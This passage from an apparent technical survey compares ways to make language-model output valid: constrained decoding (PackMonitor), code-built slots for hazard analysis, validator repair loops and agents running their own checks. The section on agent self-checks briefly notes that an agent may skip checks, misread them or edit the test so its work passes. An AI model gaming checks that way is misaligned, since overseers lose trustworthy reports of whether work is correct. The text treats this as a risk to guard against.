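The list contained 706,618 names from PyPI. The researchers converted it in advance into an automaton, a map of which characters may follow each partial name. Building the map takes about four seconds, and loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second. Responses took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long as without PackMonitor when the map was loaded from a saved copy, and 2.8 to 6.2 times as long when it was rebuilt for every request.

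In tests on five open models from 2023 and 2024, 3.3% to 8.4% of the package names they generated did not exist. PackMonitor reduced this to zero, while asking the models to review their own answers reduced it only to 2.0% to 7.6%. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, which cut its rate to 2.7% on a different set of prompts but lowered its score on a standard programming test from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left the score unchanged, as expected, since it acts only after an installation command.

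Two of the paper's reassurances conflict with its own results. It puts the longest delay at about 0.2 seconds per response, but the delay for CodeLlama was 0.58 seconds. It also describes the number of recommended packages as comparable with and without the tool, but CodeLlama's rose by about half, from 1,004 to 1,514.

The zero follows from PackMonitor's design, so it is not evidence that the packages suit the task. In one of the paper's examples, a model recommends "google-protobuf", which does not exist. If the model has already written "google-" when PackMonitor blocks the rest, it has to finish with another registered name that starts the same way. PackMonitor would also allow a package that an attacker has registered. It does not cover files that list a project's packages, and an outdated list of registered packages would make it block new ones. It also needs control over the model's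 choice of tokens, so it suits models that engineers run themselves.

### Letting code write the structure

An engineer can avoid many failures by giving the model less to write. To make five altered versions of the door controller, a program can copy the original five times, choose one transition in each copy and ask the model only for a new condition. The program then inserts the condition and saves the file. The count is right because the loop runs five times, the brackets match because a standard library writes them, and the state names are right because the program copies them from the original. The model can still supply a condition that doesn't compile or doesn't change the behaviour.

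*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) presents a hazard analysis tool that uses this approach. The tool follows the STPA method, in which analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe: a controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The language model first lists the possible losses, the hazards, and the controllers with their commands. Ordinary code then creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies.

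For a door controller with the commands "open", "close" and "stop", the code would create 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 slots. If an engineer instead asked for 12 unsafe control actions in one request, the model might return 10, or return 12 of which eight concern closing the door on somebody and none concerns stopping. A program could count the items, but the count would not show which combinations the model overlooked, whereas an empty slot would.

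Slots also make padding less likely, because the engineer doesn't have to guess how many hazards exist and the model can answer "not applicable". A similar option reduced padding in Barali and Paudel's experiment but did not eliminate it.

The guarantee covers only the controllers and commands on the list, which the model writes freely. If the model omits the command "stop", the code creates no slots for it and the analysis still looks complete. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on three systems, including an emergency brake and an infusion pump. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. Differences in the models' command lists probably account for part of that range.

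When eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers broke off early, the tool recorded them as "not applicable" and left a trace in its log. This keeps the program running, but a reader who doesn't open the log could mistake a lost answer for a judgement that no danger exists. A separate label such as "no answer" would be safer.

The approach takes programming time. If the model fills each slot in a separate request, it also takes many more requests, each of which has to repeat the description of the system. The model may then give the same answer twice, because each request leaves out its other answers. A narrow request can also give the model too little context, as probably happened under the local strategy in the Stateflow study. A program can avoid this by including the whole artefact in the request but letting the model change only part of it, as SMART does with Java methods.

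A partly filled template is a compromise between slots and a free request. In *SysTemp* (Bouamra, Poisson and colleagues, 2025), a model extracted the requirements from a description of a bicycle part, ordinary code turned them into a correct SysML v2 skeleton, and the model completed it. A parser reported errors for correction. Four of five descriptions led to error-free syntax with the skeleton, compared with only one after five rounds without it. Five cases with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are thin evidence, but the result makes sense for a language that is rare in models' training data.

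### Repair loops

In a repair loop, a program runs a validator on the output, returns any error message to the model and asks for a corrected version. This repeats until the output passes or the program reaches a limit.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* tested such a loop with four language models on 151 written descriptions of systems, for a total of 604 cases. The validator was SysIDE, which checks a whole SysML v2 model, including its names and types. Each repair request contained the original description, the latest version and the errors. In the CloudFormation study mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues ran a loop on 153 cloud infrastructure tasks with six language models from 2024 and early 2025. Their program checked the format, then the rules of the language, and then tried to create the infrastructure in an Amazon test account.

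| Attempts allowed | SysML v2, four models | CloudFormation, six models | CloudFormation, Claude 3.5 | CloudFormation, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 24.6% | 30.2% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 84.4% | – | – | – |
| 3 | 94.4% | – | – | – |
| 5 | 99.7% | 51.6% | 64.9% | 42.9% |
| 8 | 100% | – | – | – |
| 10 | – | 70.7% | 91.6% | 54.6% |
| 15 | – | 74.8% | 95.5% | 55.2% |

The SysML v2 loop needed 1.73 attempts per case on average. Each of the first three repairs removed about two thirds of the remaining failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on the first attempt in 82.8% of cases, and the other three models did so in 39% to 42%. All four reached 100% after repairs.

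Part of the difference between the two loops comes from the error messages the models saw. The SysML v2 program returned the full errors immediately. Zhang and colleagues' program at first reported only which check had failed, and gave the complete error message starting with the third failure at the same check. The short notices raised success by 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and the complete messages raised it by another 28 to 51. An engineer has no reason to withhold the complete message, so the CloudFormation loop probably took more rounds than necessary.

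Keeping the earlier attempts in the conversation also helped. Claude 3.5 needed an average of 4.55 attempts to produce a working template with the full history, and 5.41 with only the latest version and its error. Without the full history, models often reintroduced mistakes they had already corrected.

The SysML v2 results also show why a loop is useful alongside constrained decoding. Of the 295 first attempts that failed, 235 broke the grammar, which constrained decoding could have prevented. The other 60 followed the grammar but failed SysIDE's wider checks.

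When an error survived several rounds in the SysML v2 study, the model had usually not changed the code that the error message pointed to. In the CloudFormation study, the most common error was a parameter without a value, at 14.7% of all errors. Often the model had left a blank for something the request did not contain, such as an email address, which more rounds cannot supply. When a cloud engineer added written advice, all six models passed 90% within 25 attempts.

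The researchers treat the 604 successes as independent and calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 0.5%. If the four models always succeeded or failed together on a description, this upper limit would be about 2%.

Output that passes the validator often does not meet the request. The SysML v2 study did not check whether the generated models described the right system. Zhang and colleagues had an expert list the resources and settings that 51 of the tasks required, and on average only 25.2% of the final templates contained all of them. Vague requests may explain some of that shortfall. Only 8.4% of the templates passed every applicable security rule. Chen and colleagues' loop for controller programs raised the compile rate but not the share of programs that behaved correctly. In the vehicle-signal experiment, repairs failed without a code skeleton.

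A validation loop can do damage if its rule is wrong for the case. Barali and Paudel's models padded far more lists after receiving an error message that a correct, short list was too short. The validator should also report as many errors as possible at once, so that one error does not hide another, as the code fences did in Verma's study.

### Agents that check their own output

A coding agent can run the validator itself, without a separate program to manage the loop. It can also count with a script, which is more reliable than writing totals from memory. A script of a few lines is enough for the five versions of the door controller.

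```python
import json

states = {"Closed", "Opening", "Open", "Closing", "Blocked"}
versions = json.load(open("versions.json"))["versions"]

print(len(versions))
print([v["to"] for v in versions if v["to"] not in states])
```

If the file contained four versions, one of them with a transition to "Ajar", the script would print 4 and then `['Ajar']`. The agent could correct the name, write the missing version and run the script again.

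In the SysML v2 loop, a fixed program decided when the work was finished. It ran SysIDE every time, and no version could leave the loop without passing. An agent that makes this decision itself may skip the check, run it before a last edit or misread the result. If it has permission to edit the checking script, it can also change the test instead of the artefact. The program that receives the file should therefore run the same check again, which takes almost no extra effort.

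In a 2026 LAMMPS experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the automated checks as it wrote its impact script. The script passed them all, even though its system was 3.3 times too large in each direction. An agent's own checks therefore miss errors that the underlying validator cannot detect, but one script is not enough to estimate how often agents make such mistakes.

### What each method covers and costs

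| Method | Failures it addresses | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Broken formats, undeclared names and, where the service supports it, wrong list lengths | Permitted but wrong values, padding, text that breaks off | A schema for each artefact and a slow first request |
| PackMonitor | Nonexistent packages after `pip install` | Unsuitable or malicious packages | 7–28% more time, and a list to keep up to date |
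| Slots that code creates | Wrong counts, overlooked combinations, broken structure | Poor content, and parts missing from the initial list | Programming time and often more requests |
| Repair loop | Any error that the validator reports | Errors that it cannot detect, or information missing from the request | Extra attempts: 0.7 per case for SysML v2, often several for CloudFormation |
| Agent with its own checks | The same errors as a repair loop | Skipped or altered checks | Extra tokens and a safe place to run code |

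The methods work best together. For the door controller, code could create the five slots, constrained decoding could limit the state names, and a repair loop could catch conditions that don't compile. Finding version 4, whose changed condition has no effect, would still require a test that runs the controller.

### How many items to request

If some items still fail, the engineer can request more than necessary. Suppose the engineer needs 25 usable mutants of the Stateflow door and expects a usable yield of 0.69, the lower of the two possible values for GPT-4o. The average number of requests is

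25 / 0.69 ≈ 36.2

or 37 mutants in whole numbers. But an average leaves a large risk of falling short. If each mutant succeeds independently, the chance of at least 25 usable ones among *n* is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.69*ᵏ* × 0.31*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*, for *k* from 25 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

| Mutants requested | Chance of at least 25 usable ones |
|---|---|
| 37 | 65.0% |
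| 40 | 85.5% |
| 42 | 93.0% |
| 43 | 95.3% |

The engineer therefore needs to request 43 mutants for 95% confidence, assuming the model attempts all of them. Requesting that many in one response may itself lower the yield. Failures in one response are also rarely independent. If all 43 mutants share one JSON array and there is a 10% chance that a missing bracket makes it unreadable, adding more mutants to that array cannot raise the chance of success above 90%.

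Topping up in rounds requires fewer mutants and is safer. A program that needs 25 usable mutants requests 37 in several small batches, checks them and counts the usable ones. If 23 pass, it requests three more to get the missing two, since about 69% are usable (2 / 0.69 ≈ 2.9). Requesting one at a time would take 36.2 mutants on average instead of 43, but would involve more waiting. The program needs a maximum number of rounds, because a model that has run out of valid items may start to invent them.

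Duplicates further increase the number of mutants the engineer has to request. On the door, 40.6% of GPT-4o's mutants were duplicates. If the same share of the usable mutants were duplicates, the yield of distinct, usable mutants would be 0.69 × 0.594 ≈ 0.41, and the engineer would have to request 61 on average.

Even 61 may be too low, because duplicates become more common as the set grows. Suppose a model picks at random from 60 equally likely faults. After *m* usable mutants, the expected number of distinct ones is

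60 × (1 − (59/60)*ᵐ*)

Reaching 25 distinct faults takes about 32 usable mutants, or 47 requests at a yield of 0.69. Reaching 40 takes about 65 usable mutants, or 95 requests, so 60% more distinct faults take twice as many requests. Real models favour some faults over others, which makes repeats even more frequent. If the model only ever produces 20 different faults, it will not reach 25 however many mutants the program requests, so the engineer has to change the prompt, the examples or the model.
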